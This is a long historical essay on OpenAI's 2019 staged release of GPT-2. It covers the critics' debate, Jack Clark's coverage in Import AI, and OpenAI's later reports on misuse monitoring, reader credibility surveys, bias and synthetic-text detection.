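# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter on the staged release of GPT-2

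## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and the criticism it drew

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, because its staff feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described the decision as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

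Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director and one of seven people credited with writing *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that announced GPT-2. He also wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research and policy, so its readers heard about the decision to withhold the model from someone involved in it. Journalists did not always distinguish between his newsletter, his remarks on Twitter and to reporters, and OpenAI's statements as an organisation. The Next Web, for instance, attributed passages of the announcement to Clark alone.

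### The model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a text from all the words before it. The training data was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, the researchers followed links from Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's voting points. The largest of the model's four sizes has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It is a direct enlargement of OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data.

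The researchers wanted to see what a model could learn from this one task without special training for any other. In the technical paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using any of the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. On LAMBADA, which tests word prediction over long passages, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next word, and humans score roughly 1 to 2.

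Most of the public attention went to the writing samples, especially a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Ryan Lowe, a researcher who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the story shocked him. In late 2016, he had searched his dialogue model's output for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. OpenAI was fairly open that its staff had picked the samples by hand, that the model sometimes repeated itself or wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it gave a reasonable sample only about half the time.

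### What OpenAI published, and its reasons

On 14 February OpenAI released the smallest model, the code for generating text from it and the technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger models. The weights are a model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.

OpenAI attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed four it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It also argued that such models, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns.

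In its announcement, OpenAI called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that other groups could reproduce the model, but thought withholding the weights would limit how many could do so at first and give researchers more time to discuss norms for what to publish and when. It pointed out that biotechnology and computer security had long had such debates. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

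In February, OpenAI did not promise to release anything more, so its critics were attacking a refusal with no end date. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to its post, meaning the publication of a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between steps to study the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report Clark co-wrote at the end of the process, described the February release as the first step of a staged release.

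| Release | Parameters as first stated | Parameters as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 117 million | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 345 million | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 762 million | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The two columns describe the same models. OpenAI explained in the notes to its code repository, *gpt-2*, that its original parameter counts were wrong "due to an error". Texts from the first half of 2019 therefore use the names 117M and 345M, and later ones use 124M and 355M. OpenAI was using the corrected figures by August, in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The exact day of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

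### The charge of exaggeration

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, criticized the announcement on his blog Approximately Correct, in a post that Zeus News reposted. He thought the research was good but ordinary, an advance he would expect within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories, so he asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. He did not deny that fake text carries risks, and had himself trained a network in 2015 to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he complained that OpenAI had a history of using its blog to push immature work into the news, and had probably orchestrated the coverage this time too.

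Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, was blunter. She called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter and accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. She told Vincent (2019), in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, that withholding GPT-2 would hamper academics, most of whom could not afford to rebuild it, but would not stop a state running online propaganda, which could rebuild it fairly easily.

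Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted that a lack of good prose was holding propagandists back. He told Vincent that much misinformation consists of pieces copied from other stories, and that spam filters check signals such as the sender's IP address as well as the writing. He objected that people had used the words "too dangerous" casually, without much experimental evidence.

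The phrase "too dangerous" came from headlines such as Wired's "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", not from OpenAI's announcement. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI's social impact at OpenAI, asked critics to separate what the laboratory had said from what others had said. He told Vincent that OpenAI had meant to warn about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2, and conceded that "we should have been more precise on that distinction". He still defended the caution, arguing that nobody can take back a model once it has been released.

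Kaj, a commenter on Lipton's blog, wrote that OpenAI had already conceded that others would replicate GPT-2 and had withheld it only to start a discussion and buy a little time. Lipton replied that trying to address a question is different from answering it convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to open a serious conversation.

Both sides expected replication but disagreed over whether a short delay was worth having. That depends on how people use the delay, and Lipton had a point here. In February, OpenAI proposed using the time mainly for discussion and suggested that governments monitor the technology. It waited until May to publish a large set of GPT-2's outputs and a first analysis to help others build detectors. Lipton's other complaint, that the work was not news, is weaker. Another commenter, who had published in machine learning decades earlier, told him that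 people outside the field had no idea programs could now write long coherent passages.

### Journalists before researchers

OpenAI briefed selected reporters in advance under an embargo and let some of them try the model. Their stories appeared together on 14 February, including MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). Five days later, Matt Gardner, a researcher in natural language processing, complained on Twitter, "No researchers that I know of got to see the large model". He said journalists had seen it, and took this as proof that OpenAI had deliberately hyped the story. The Next Web reproduced his post.

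The Next Web pointed out that embargoes are routine, and Brundage said that OpenAI had used its contact with reporters to restrain them. Its staff told reporters that the model sometimes breaks and hoped they would see this and write about it. Brundage told Vincent that this had happened, though perhaps less than OpenAI had imagined. He also said that OpenAI had consulted outside experts about the risks and was thinking of inviting more people to test the model.

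None of this resolves Gardner's complaint. Someone reading a draft cannot check its claims about what a model does, and the people best able to find GPT-2's weak points had no access to it. Even Sam Bowman, a New York University professor whom OpenAI thanked for comments on its draft, told Axios that the move felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without a real long-term gain in safety.

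The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that OpenAI should give the full model to academics, since independent researchers could not otherwise study the risks or look for ways to reduce them. ACM SIGAI (2019), the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, relayed the EFF's warning that a unilateral step by a respected laboratory endangered the field's practice of open publication. On a panel that month, hosted by the podcast TWIML as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), the OpenAI researchers Brundage and Amanda Askell faced several critics, including Anandkumar. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Brundage and Askell said that OpenAI was not confident the model would do more good than harm and had considered a partnership scheme for vetted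 researchers. In May OpenAI went some way towards meeting the EFF's demand for academic access when it began sharing the two larger models with partners.

### Secrecy and public awareness

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, objected on different grounds. His Gradient article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop, which any schoolchild can use, has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang concluded that the best protection against a deceptive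 technology is to make its power as widely known as possible.

He also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be misused. In the famous sample about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and he thought the absurd prompt made absurd output look better than it was. He accepted that a short delay between publishing a paper and releasing its code might be wise for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, but he thought OpenAI should commit to a release date if it considered GPT-2 to be one.

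Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered him in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Human astroturfers are slow and expensive, and earlier automated campaigns were detectable because they repeated themselves. Fake comments to the US Federal Communications Commission against net neutrality, for example, used nearly identical wording. A model like GPT-2 could generate endless short, varied comments on any article, because a comment does not need the consistency that a long story does.

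Zelikman thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people communicate mostly in words and use pictures as support. He thought a public that learned to distrust all online text could require verified identities, and so lose anonymity, or listen only to a trusted circle, which would reinforce echo chambers. Longer, more complex posts might keep machines out, he thought, but only until the models improved.

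The two essays agree more than their titles suggest. Zelikman expected someone to put a copy online within months, and he wanted OpenAI to share the model with non-profit institutions under contract. He disagreed with Zhang about the end date. He wrote that he would have favoured a delay of some months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. He thought an open-ended refusal to release the model put more pressure on them.

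Zhang's argument about awareness is complicated by the fact that withholding GPT-2 probably made it far more famous than an ordinary release would have. But that fame came from headlines, which Ruder called "fear-mongering" in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*. People learned that a frightening text generator existed but had little chance to find out what it could and could not do.

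### Jeremy Howard's estimate

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse for some time. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) defended the press coverage in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and that showing something is possible often matters more than the engineering behind it.

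He then estimated roughly what withholding the model would achieve by working out the cost of training a similar one. The first GPT had taken eight graphics processors (GPUs) a month to train, so a model ten times larger would need about eighty for a month. Renting a server with eight GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000. Trial and error might double that to $100,000. A patient group could instead buy eight GPUs and train the model in ten months for around $20,000.

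Howard therefore expected that it would take at least a couple of months for anyone to replicate the model, and he considered the delay a gain. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such warning is called a "zero-day", and Howard was reluctant to make zero-days acceptable in AI. The $100,000 price also worried him, because a foreign power trying to swing an election could easily afford it while small organisations could not, which would leave the defenders without the tool.

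He was at first undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model: "Frankly, I don't know." Within days he told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here", even if it had communicated poorly.

### Clark's replies

Clark answered critics on Twitter from the start. He repeated OpenAI's reasons to Anandkumar, saying that people might use the technology to impersonate others or fabricate news. Lipton remarked that Clark, the former communications manager, had put his "communications cap" back on for the exchange, but conceded that both sides might be partly right and that the worry could well be sincere.

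In an interview that Vincent reported for The Verge, Clark compared GPT-2 with the face-swapping programs behind deepfakes. Their makers had released them as open source, and people around the world soon used them for purposes that included non-consensual pornography. Anandkumar and Howard had in mind a state or another well-funded group, which could train its own model whatever OpenAI did. Their arguments leave out individuals like those who used the deepfake programs, who could never have built the software but could download it. Withholding the weights does help against such people, at least until someone else publishes an equivalent.

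On 15 February Clark wrote, in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced, that part of the idea was "to have this conversation so we can figure out better approaches". On Twitter he left open how to judge the risk of a system whose abilities only testing can reveal, and who should judge it. He soon discussed the reaction to GPT-2 in Import AI as well.

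## What Import AI said about GPT-2 during 2019

Import AI is mainly a digest of new research. Clark summarised each paper in a few paragraphs and usually ended with his own opinion, under the heading "Why this matters". In *Import AI 140*, for example, he summarised a dataset for tracking cars across a city, published by researchers from Nvidia and two universities, and wrote under that heading that he would have liked them to discuss surveillance. He put news from his employer in a section called "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", where "we" means OpenAI. Matthew van der Merwe wrote a separate policy section, which Clark edited lightly, and each issue closed with a short science-fiction story by Clark.

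Clark first covered GPT-2 in the newsletter's OpenAI section, without a "Why this matters" comment. Over the following months he wrote more about how other people handled risky research than about OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages.

### The February item

Issue 134 was the first after the announcement. Its title mentioned robots, machine translation and fake audio. Clark placed GPT-2 near the end, between van der Merwe's section and the story, and introduced it with OpenAI's one-sentence summary of what the model could do. He added that OpenAI had discussed the policy implications of releasing ever larger models, and that this had set off a "fairly significant and robust discussion" about GPT-2, publication norms, and how to engage journalists and researchers on such topics.

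The longest part of the item is about Twitter. Clark had just spent three or four days at the center of an argument there that many people were following. When he was a journalist, his stories had put him in that position for a day or two at most. The experience made him more sympathetic to articles about how frequent Twitter use affects people's mental health.

Clark did not mention that OpenAI had withheld the larger models, or why, and he did not defend the decision. Subscribers who skipped the link to OpenAI's post would not have learned what the argument was about, though most probably knew already from the headlines. Clark had been answering critics on Twitter all week, but he repeated none of those answers in his newsletter.

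Clark also discussed misuse in two other items from February. In issue 133, he covered a bill by US senator Ben Sasse against malicious deepfakes, which it defined as recordings altered so that a reasonable person would take them for real. Offenders would face up to two years in prison, or ten if the fake could be expected to affect politics or facilitate violence. Clark thought it sensible to punish people for harmful uses, and he was glad that the bill left basic research alone. That position is compatible with OpenAI's decision days later to hold back its own model, since doing so did not involve asking for legal limits on anyone's research.

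The other item, in issue 134, was about fake audio. Google had released thousands of phrases spoken by 68 synthetic voices, so that entrants in a competition called ASVspoof could train programs to detect fake speech. Clark welcomed a company discussing the side effects of its own technology, but he doubted that training better and better detectors against better and better generators "has an end-state that is stable". He was writing only about audio, but the same doubt applies to detectors of synthetic text, which OpenAI tried to help people build in May by publishing a large set of GPT-2's outputs.

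### Licences, code and review boards

In issue 135, Clark described Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), legal terms that developers can attach to AI software. One licence covers the source code and another binds the end user. Both forbid a list of harmful uses, such as surveillance and crime prediction, and allow the rest. The group behind RAIL argued that developers of open-source software particularly need such terms, because the same tool can help diagnose cancer or power a surveillance system. One of its members, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, had also co-written an essay proposing the use of peer review to reduce the harms of computing research.

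Clark saw the licences as a sign of how anxious some developers had become. He thought they could give developers slight control over their work, but pointed out that malicious people would probably ignore them. Withholding a model avoids this weakness, because a spammer can ignore a licence but cannot run a model without its weights. Clark did not make this argument, though it would have supported OpenAI's decision.

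In issue 137, Clark featured a blog post by John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, about a debate closer to the one over GPT-2. Researchers were arguing about whether they should have to publish code and data with their papers so that others could reproduce the results. Langford wanted conferences to encourage this without requiring it. He called reproducibility "a value but not an absolute value" and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he thought was well worth publishing even though few people could easily reproduce it. He had seen no evidence yet that sceptical reviewers couldn't weigh reproducibility against a paper's other merits. The ICML conference was already trying a voluntary policy that year.

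Clark presented the post as part of a conflict between reproducible research and the prevention of abuse. He called balancing the two "one of the main challenges of current AI research" and described the conversation about it as important and difficult. This is his clearest statement on publication norms from the first months after GPT-2, though it mentions neither GPT-2 nor OpenAI. It also goes further than the passages he quoted from Langford, because AlphaGo Zero is hard to reproduce but nobody was worried about people misusing it. The point about misuse came from Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, whom Clark cited as saying that authors might sometimes publish a paper but restrict some details.

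Clark returned to reproducibility in *Import AI 141*, but did not discuss misuse. NeurIPS, which he called the world's most significant AI conference, had introduced a reproducibility checklist and now expected, but did not require, authors to submit code. The code did not have to run, which helped company researchers whose experiments depended on private data or systems. Clark thought that much of the anxiety about reproducibility came from the gap in resources between universities and corporate laboratories, and that a careful policy might narrow that gap. In February, Anandkumar had complained about the same gap.

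In the same issue, van der Merwe wrote the newsletter's most detailed discussion that spring of publication norms. The Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and nonprofit groups, had held an event with OpenAI on openness in research. According to van der Merwe, OpenAI's partial release of GPT-2 had partly prompted the event. His item was also the first in Import AI to mention that the release had been partial.

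The participants played the review board of an imaginary AI company and had to decide whether to publish an advance that people might misuse. They concluded that when others are doing similar work, a laboratory that withholds its own can realistically only delay publication, not prevent it. They thought AI laboratories could learn from how computer security researchers disclose flaws. They also found that it is easier to reduce risks while designing a project than after finishing it.

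In a survey afterwards, people agreed that institutions should have common norms and review procedures, but not on what these should be. Some thought openness was generally best, some would consider review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. The conclusions about delay and computer security closely resemble OpenAI's reasoning in February. Since OpenAI helped organise the event, these conclusions are weak evidence that the wider field had come to agree with it.

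Clark had asked on Twitter in February who should judge the risks of a system like GPT-2. The question came up again in issue 145, when he covered a Nature essay by Yochai Benkler of Harvard. Benkler thought companies had too much power over how researchers study the social effects of AI and wanted more public money for independent work. Clark agreed that society needed fairer representation in these decisions. He added that many governments are reluctant to pay for their own technical expertise and tend to rely on industry. GPT-2 was an example of this problem, since OpenAI's own staff had assessed its risks.

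### A game, a chatbot and two omissions

GPT-2 next appeared in issue 144, where Clark recommended AI Dungeon, an online text adventure in which a GPT-2 model writes the scenes and the player picks from a set of options. He wrote that a big language model plus some crafted sentences equals fun. In the OpenAI section of the same issue, he mentioned GPT-2 as a forerunner of MuseNet, a program that composes music. He did not discuss misuse in either place. His tone makes sense, since the public could then download only the smallest version of GPT-2, and a game is the kind of harmless use that OpenAI had wanted to allow.

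Two issues later, Clark reported that Hugging Face, a startup that makes language software, had followed OpenAI's example. It had published a demonstration, a tutorial and code for building a chatbot on top of GPT-2, but was holding back a larger version. It feared that people would use the full model to improve spam bots or for "mass catfishing and identity fraud" (catfishing is using a false identity to lure people online). The company said it was aligning itself with OpenAI and would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did.

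Clark labelled Hugging Face's decision to wait "Ethics in action" without further comment. It deserved more, because many of the February critics had assumed that other developers would rebuild the model and publish it. Hugging Face had the skill and a commercial reason to do so, yet it held back. But it had tied itself to OpenAI's schedule instead of judging independently when release would be safe, so it would wait only as long as OpenAI did.

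Issue 146 also has an item, "AI… for Bad!", about a workshop at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, where researchers designed harmful or undesirable systems to see how people might abuse their work. Clark thought that prototyping harms could be "pretty useful for calibrating thinking about threats and opportunities", gave GPT-2 as an example, and offered to help organise another such event. The mention of GPT-2 is only two words in brackets, but it suggests that he valued the model partly as a way to study a danger before it became common.

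Clark missed two obvious chances to take this further. In May OpenAI released the second-smallest model and began sharing the larger ones with partners, but no issue from then until number 151, on 17 June, covered this. They also left out Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced in May in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Its makers published the smaller versions and gave the largest only to research teams that applied. They explained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this. They also argued that Grover was good at detecting fake news because it was good at writing it. Clark had doubted that approach in February, when Google tried it for audio.

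### Researchers who discuss misuse

Throughout the spring, Clark argued that researchers should write about how people might abuse their work. He had wanted such a discussion in the paper on tracking cars, which lacked one. In issue 147, he found it encouraging that employees of ASRC Federal, a supplier to the US government, raised the problem in a paper on automated weapons. In the same issue, he wondered how to foresee the misuse of a four-legged robot that anyone could build for under $3,000. He suggested tracking how much such a machine costs, how much expertise it takes to build, and how easily people can customise it. In February, Howard had already estimated what it would cost to copy GPT-2.

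Issue 147 ends with a story about persuasive text. A man earns $30 by rating messages that advertise a meal replacement, each of which plays on something in his life, including a recent bereavement. He knows he is being manipulated but still gives the messages high scores. Clark listed "Better language models for targeted synthetic text generation" among his inspirations. OpenAI's February list of misuses did not include personalised advertising of this kind, which could be legal.

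Clark's fullest discussion of a paper's ethics came in issue 150. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Adobe and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics had made a tool that changes what a person says in a video. The user edits the transcript, and the program finds mouth movements elsewhere in the footage that fit the new words and blends them in. It needs about an hour of video of the speaker. In tests with about 2,900 people, viewers judged the edited clips to be real about 60% of the time, compared with 82% for untouched ones. The researchers warned that people could use the tool to falsely attribute statements to someone. They wanted videos made with it to be clearly recognisable as synthetic, and called for more work on detection.

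Clark called this acknowledgement "a healthy pre-requisite to the cultivation of new community norms around publication". The word "pre-requisite" suggests that he thought discussing ethics was only the beginning. But he did not say whether the researchers had released the tool or whether they should, which was the question that had divided people over GPT-2. He also said that faking video had been extremely expensive and was becoming cheap, so people would soon have to rely on the systems around a piece of media to know if it was genuine.

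The story in issue 150 deals with the question of release. A hacker who wants to paint sunsets into the night sky writes software that learns to imitate anything a camera records, and he puts the code online. Other people use it for "murder-filters" and "atrocity simulators". He tells an interviewer that he dislikes these uses but isn't responsible for them, because nobody could have predicted them and a tool that works on any part of reality can't be limited to the nice parts. Clark wrote that the story was inspired by arguments for and against various treatments of "dual use" technology, which has both good and harmful applications. Clark doesn't tell the reader whether to believe the hacker.

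### Cheap speeches and cheap trolls

In June, Clark (2019) returned to GPT-2 in *Import AI 151*, describing how researchers affiliated with the United Nations and Durham University had trained a language model to imitate speeches at the UN General Assembly. They took a model pretrained on Wikipedia articles and trained it further on 7,507 speeches from 1970 to 2015, which took about 13 hours and cost as little as $7.80. Some of the results read like real speeches, although the model had more trouble with inflammatory ones because the data contained few examples.

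The researchers warned that such models would spread, because others might release what OpenAI had held back. They recommended monitoring AI-generated content and studying its effects on human rights. Clark commented that the paper showed "the concern some people feel" about powerful models, and that society needed to think creatively about the misuses easiest to foresee.

The price is notable because Howard had thought that copying GPT-2 might cost $100,000. The UN researchers used an older and much smaller kind of model, but that may be enough for someone who only wants a passable imitation of a politician, and OpenAI could not stop that person by withholding GPT-2.

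Similarly, another item in the issue reports that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, had paid $250 for a Russian troll campaign against a website it had set up as a test. The campaign produced 730 tweets from 25 accounts and about 100 forum and blog posts. Clark asked in his headline what would happen when people could buy such attacks with AI built in, though the item doesn't suggest that these trolls used AI. If a campaign was already that cheap, Delip Rao had good reason to doubt, as he did in February, that a lack of decent prose was holding propagandists back.

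Clark also told his readers that he had testified the week before at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes. He had tried to convey how useful AI is while arguing for measures to make society more resilient to cheap fake media. To prepare, he had asked for suggestions through a public form on Twitter and received around 25 responses. He thought this had worked well for bringing the AI community into a policy debate. His short account of the hearing does not mention GPT-2.

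### The August release

GPT-2 returned to the OpenAI section in August, when Clark announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model in *Import AI 161*. In a few lines, he linked to a report on OpenAI's experience with staged release, a legal agreement that organisations could use to share large models privately, a website where anyone could try the model, and a magazine article about OpenAI's caution. He did not summarise the report or mention other groups' efforts to replicate GPT-2. Earlier in the year, he had pointed out that malicious people would ignore a licence. The sharing agreement partly avoids that problem, because a laboratory can choose its partners before sharing a model.

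A few issues earlier, in issue 157, Clark had given more space to other people's thinking about release. He summarised work by researchers at the Thoughtful Technology Project and Cambridge University, who argued that there are options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. They said authors can decide what to publish, from a bare idea to a working system, when to publish it, and who gets access, from the whole public down to people who have passed an approval process. One option they listed for timing was the staged release of increasingly powerful systems. OpenAI had by then made all three kinds of choice with GPT-2. The researchers also urged authors to work with outside experts to understand the risks of their research.

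Clark did not apply such ideas to everything he covered. In issue 159 he wrote about a program that imitates a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. The results were still unconvincing, but he expected others to build better versions. He was unsure what would happen once synthetic content was everywhere. He linked to the code without asking whether its author should have published it.

He did ask that question in issue 161, about FSGAN, a program that swaps one person's face for another's in a video. Unlike earlier face-swapping programs, it did not have to be trained on the particular faces involved. Its makers, at two Israeli universities, felt strongly that they had to publish such technology, both to encourage work on detection and to force lawmakers to set clear policies. Clark accepted the first reason but found it "very unclear" that publishing a technology without an associated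 policy campaign could change anything. He thought policymakers would simply be surprised by what it could do.

This is the closest Clark came in these issues to arguing for OpenAI's approach, and he was writing about somebody else's work. OpenAI does well by this standard, since it had raised the policy questions when it announced GPT-2 and Clark had gone to Congress in June. Clark explained why researchers should talk to policymakers, but he left open whether OpenAI also needed to hold the model back, because a laboratory can brief lawmakers and publish its model on the same day.

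## OpenAI's follow-up reports compared with the newsletter

OpenAI used its own documents to make the case for holding back GPT-2. It updated the original announcement in May. In August it published a follow-up post and a long report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which it revised in November when it released the full model. Clark is third on the report's author list, which is in descending order of contribution.

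### How staged release and sharing worked

The larger versions of GPT-2 generally write more coherently than the smaller ones, so OpenAI could use what it learned from one release to decide about the next. In May it released the 355M model with outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text and a simple detector. The outputs let outsiders study the large models' writing without having the models.

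In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change that plan. It did not say how much misuse would change it. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and that the field urgently needed a principled way to do it.

Partnership-based sharing gave four research groups access to the larger models before the public. Cornell University studied whether readers believe synthetic text, and a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon was designing tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors work after GPT-2 has been fine-tuned, or trained further on a specialised set of texts. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive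 the model, generated text from it through a secure interface, or both.

The agreement limited each partner to approved research and barred it from sharing the model. The partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was very limited. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

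These terms gave OpenAI a good deal of power over the people checking its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, raised the concern that outside auditors might expect to lose early access if they shared unflattering outputs. It proposed that a neutral board choose who gets access. The notice clause makes the concern reasonable, although the Middlebury group published findings awkward for OpenAI.

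Sharing was also slow because each agreement took detailed negotiation, Solaiman and colleagues wrote, and every extra partner made a leak or a hack more likely. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms. Access for four partners was much narrower than the general academic access that the EFF had asked for in February.

### The search for misuse

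OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with few skills, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and the highest was well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and policymakers.

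"Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models" found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but nobody clearly attempting it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the lower tiers of malicious actors were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They still expected that someone would eventually build an easy interface that unskilled people could abuse.

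This was an important part of OpenAI's case for releasing the full model, but the evidence was limited. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that reading public forums reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Anandkumar and Howard had worried about these well-funded groups in February. The monitoring also covered months when the public had only the smaller models, so it could not show what people would do with the largest one.

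### Whether readers believed it

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran two sets of surveys. In the first, GPT-2 continued a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a person kept only the few most readable versions from each batch of 20 or 25. According to the methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the first stage began on 24 July 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 125 people per version of the story.

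Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible around 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for the real article. In its August post, OpenAI cited one group of readers in which 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for the genuine ones. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

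The second survey dropped human selection to imitate someone producing disinformation in bulk. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

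The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though 19 readers gave the full model perfect marks and 14 gave them to the 774M model. Readers often explained errors away, and some who noticed inaccuracies still rated a story highly because it seemed plausible. Several suspected "fake news", but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story. The models generated every story from the same article, so the scores may not hold for other subjects.

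OpenAI wrote in November that the small gain over the 774M model made it more inclined to release the full model. That argument depends on the 774M model already being public. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model, a significant difference. This shows a weakness of staged release, because a laboratory that compares each model only with the previous one can gradually work up to publishing a model it would not have published all at once.

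### Extremist text and bias

The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write their propaganda. They fine-tuned a separate version on writings from each of four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. They prompted each version to generate about 50 texts. Because ideology is hard to measure directly, they compared the vocabulary of the texts and checked whether software that groups documents by topic would separate them by ideology.

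The groups were fairly distinct. Most of the texts kept to the ideology of their sources, though occasional passages argued the opposite. The researchers still planned to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the texts from real ones. Their October paper shows that GPT-2 can imitate extremist writing, but not whether the imitations would persuade anyone. OpenAI released the full model the following month. Anyone could already fine-tune the smaller models, so withholding the largest would have limited the quality of such text without preventing it.

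OpenAI's staff tested GPT-2 for bias by giving it the beginnings of sentences, collecting at least 100 continuations of each, and sorting them by hand. The model tended to describe criminals as male and police suspects as white or black. It associated God mainly with Christianity. Male victims in its text were more often shot or beaten, while female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic violence. Solaiman and colleagues thought these patterns might reflect the training data, and in some cases real crime statistics.

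They found no significant difference between the 774M and full models on gender, race or religion. With so few prompts and roughly a hundred answers to each, such a test can reveal a strong bias but could easily miss a modest difference between models. The models did differ on language. When the staff typed a sentence in Bangla about eating bananas, both models produced mostly English or gibberish, but the full model produced Bangla and related languages more often.

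OpenAI had no accepted method to follow and called this work preliminary. It published a model card, a short document describing a model's limits, to warn users.

### Detecting synthetic text

The detector that OpenAI published in May relied on how often words and pairs of words occur. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. Someone trying to avoid detection could therefore change that setting. They could also fine-tune the model, since accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI did so on Amazon reviews.

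In November OpenAI released a better detector, built on Facebook's language model RoBERTa. It recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, although it needed roughly 70 words of text to get above 90%. Text from larger models was harder to detect, but training the detector on it also made the detector better at recognising text from smaller models.

RoBERTa also beat a GPT-2 model of the same size at this task. That partly contradicts Zellers and colleagues, who had argued that a text generator is the best defence against its own fakes. If a different kind of model detects better, defenders mainly need samples of the generator's output, which OpenAI had published in May. But a fixed set of samples cannot cover every version that someone might fine-tune.

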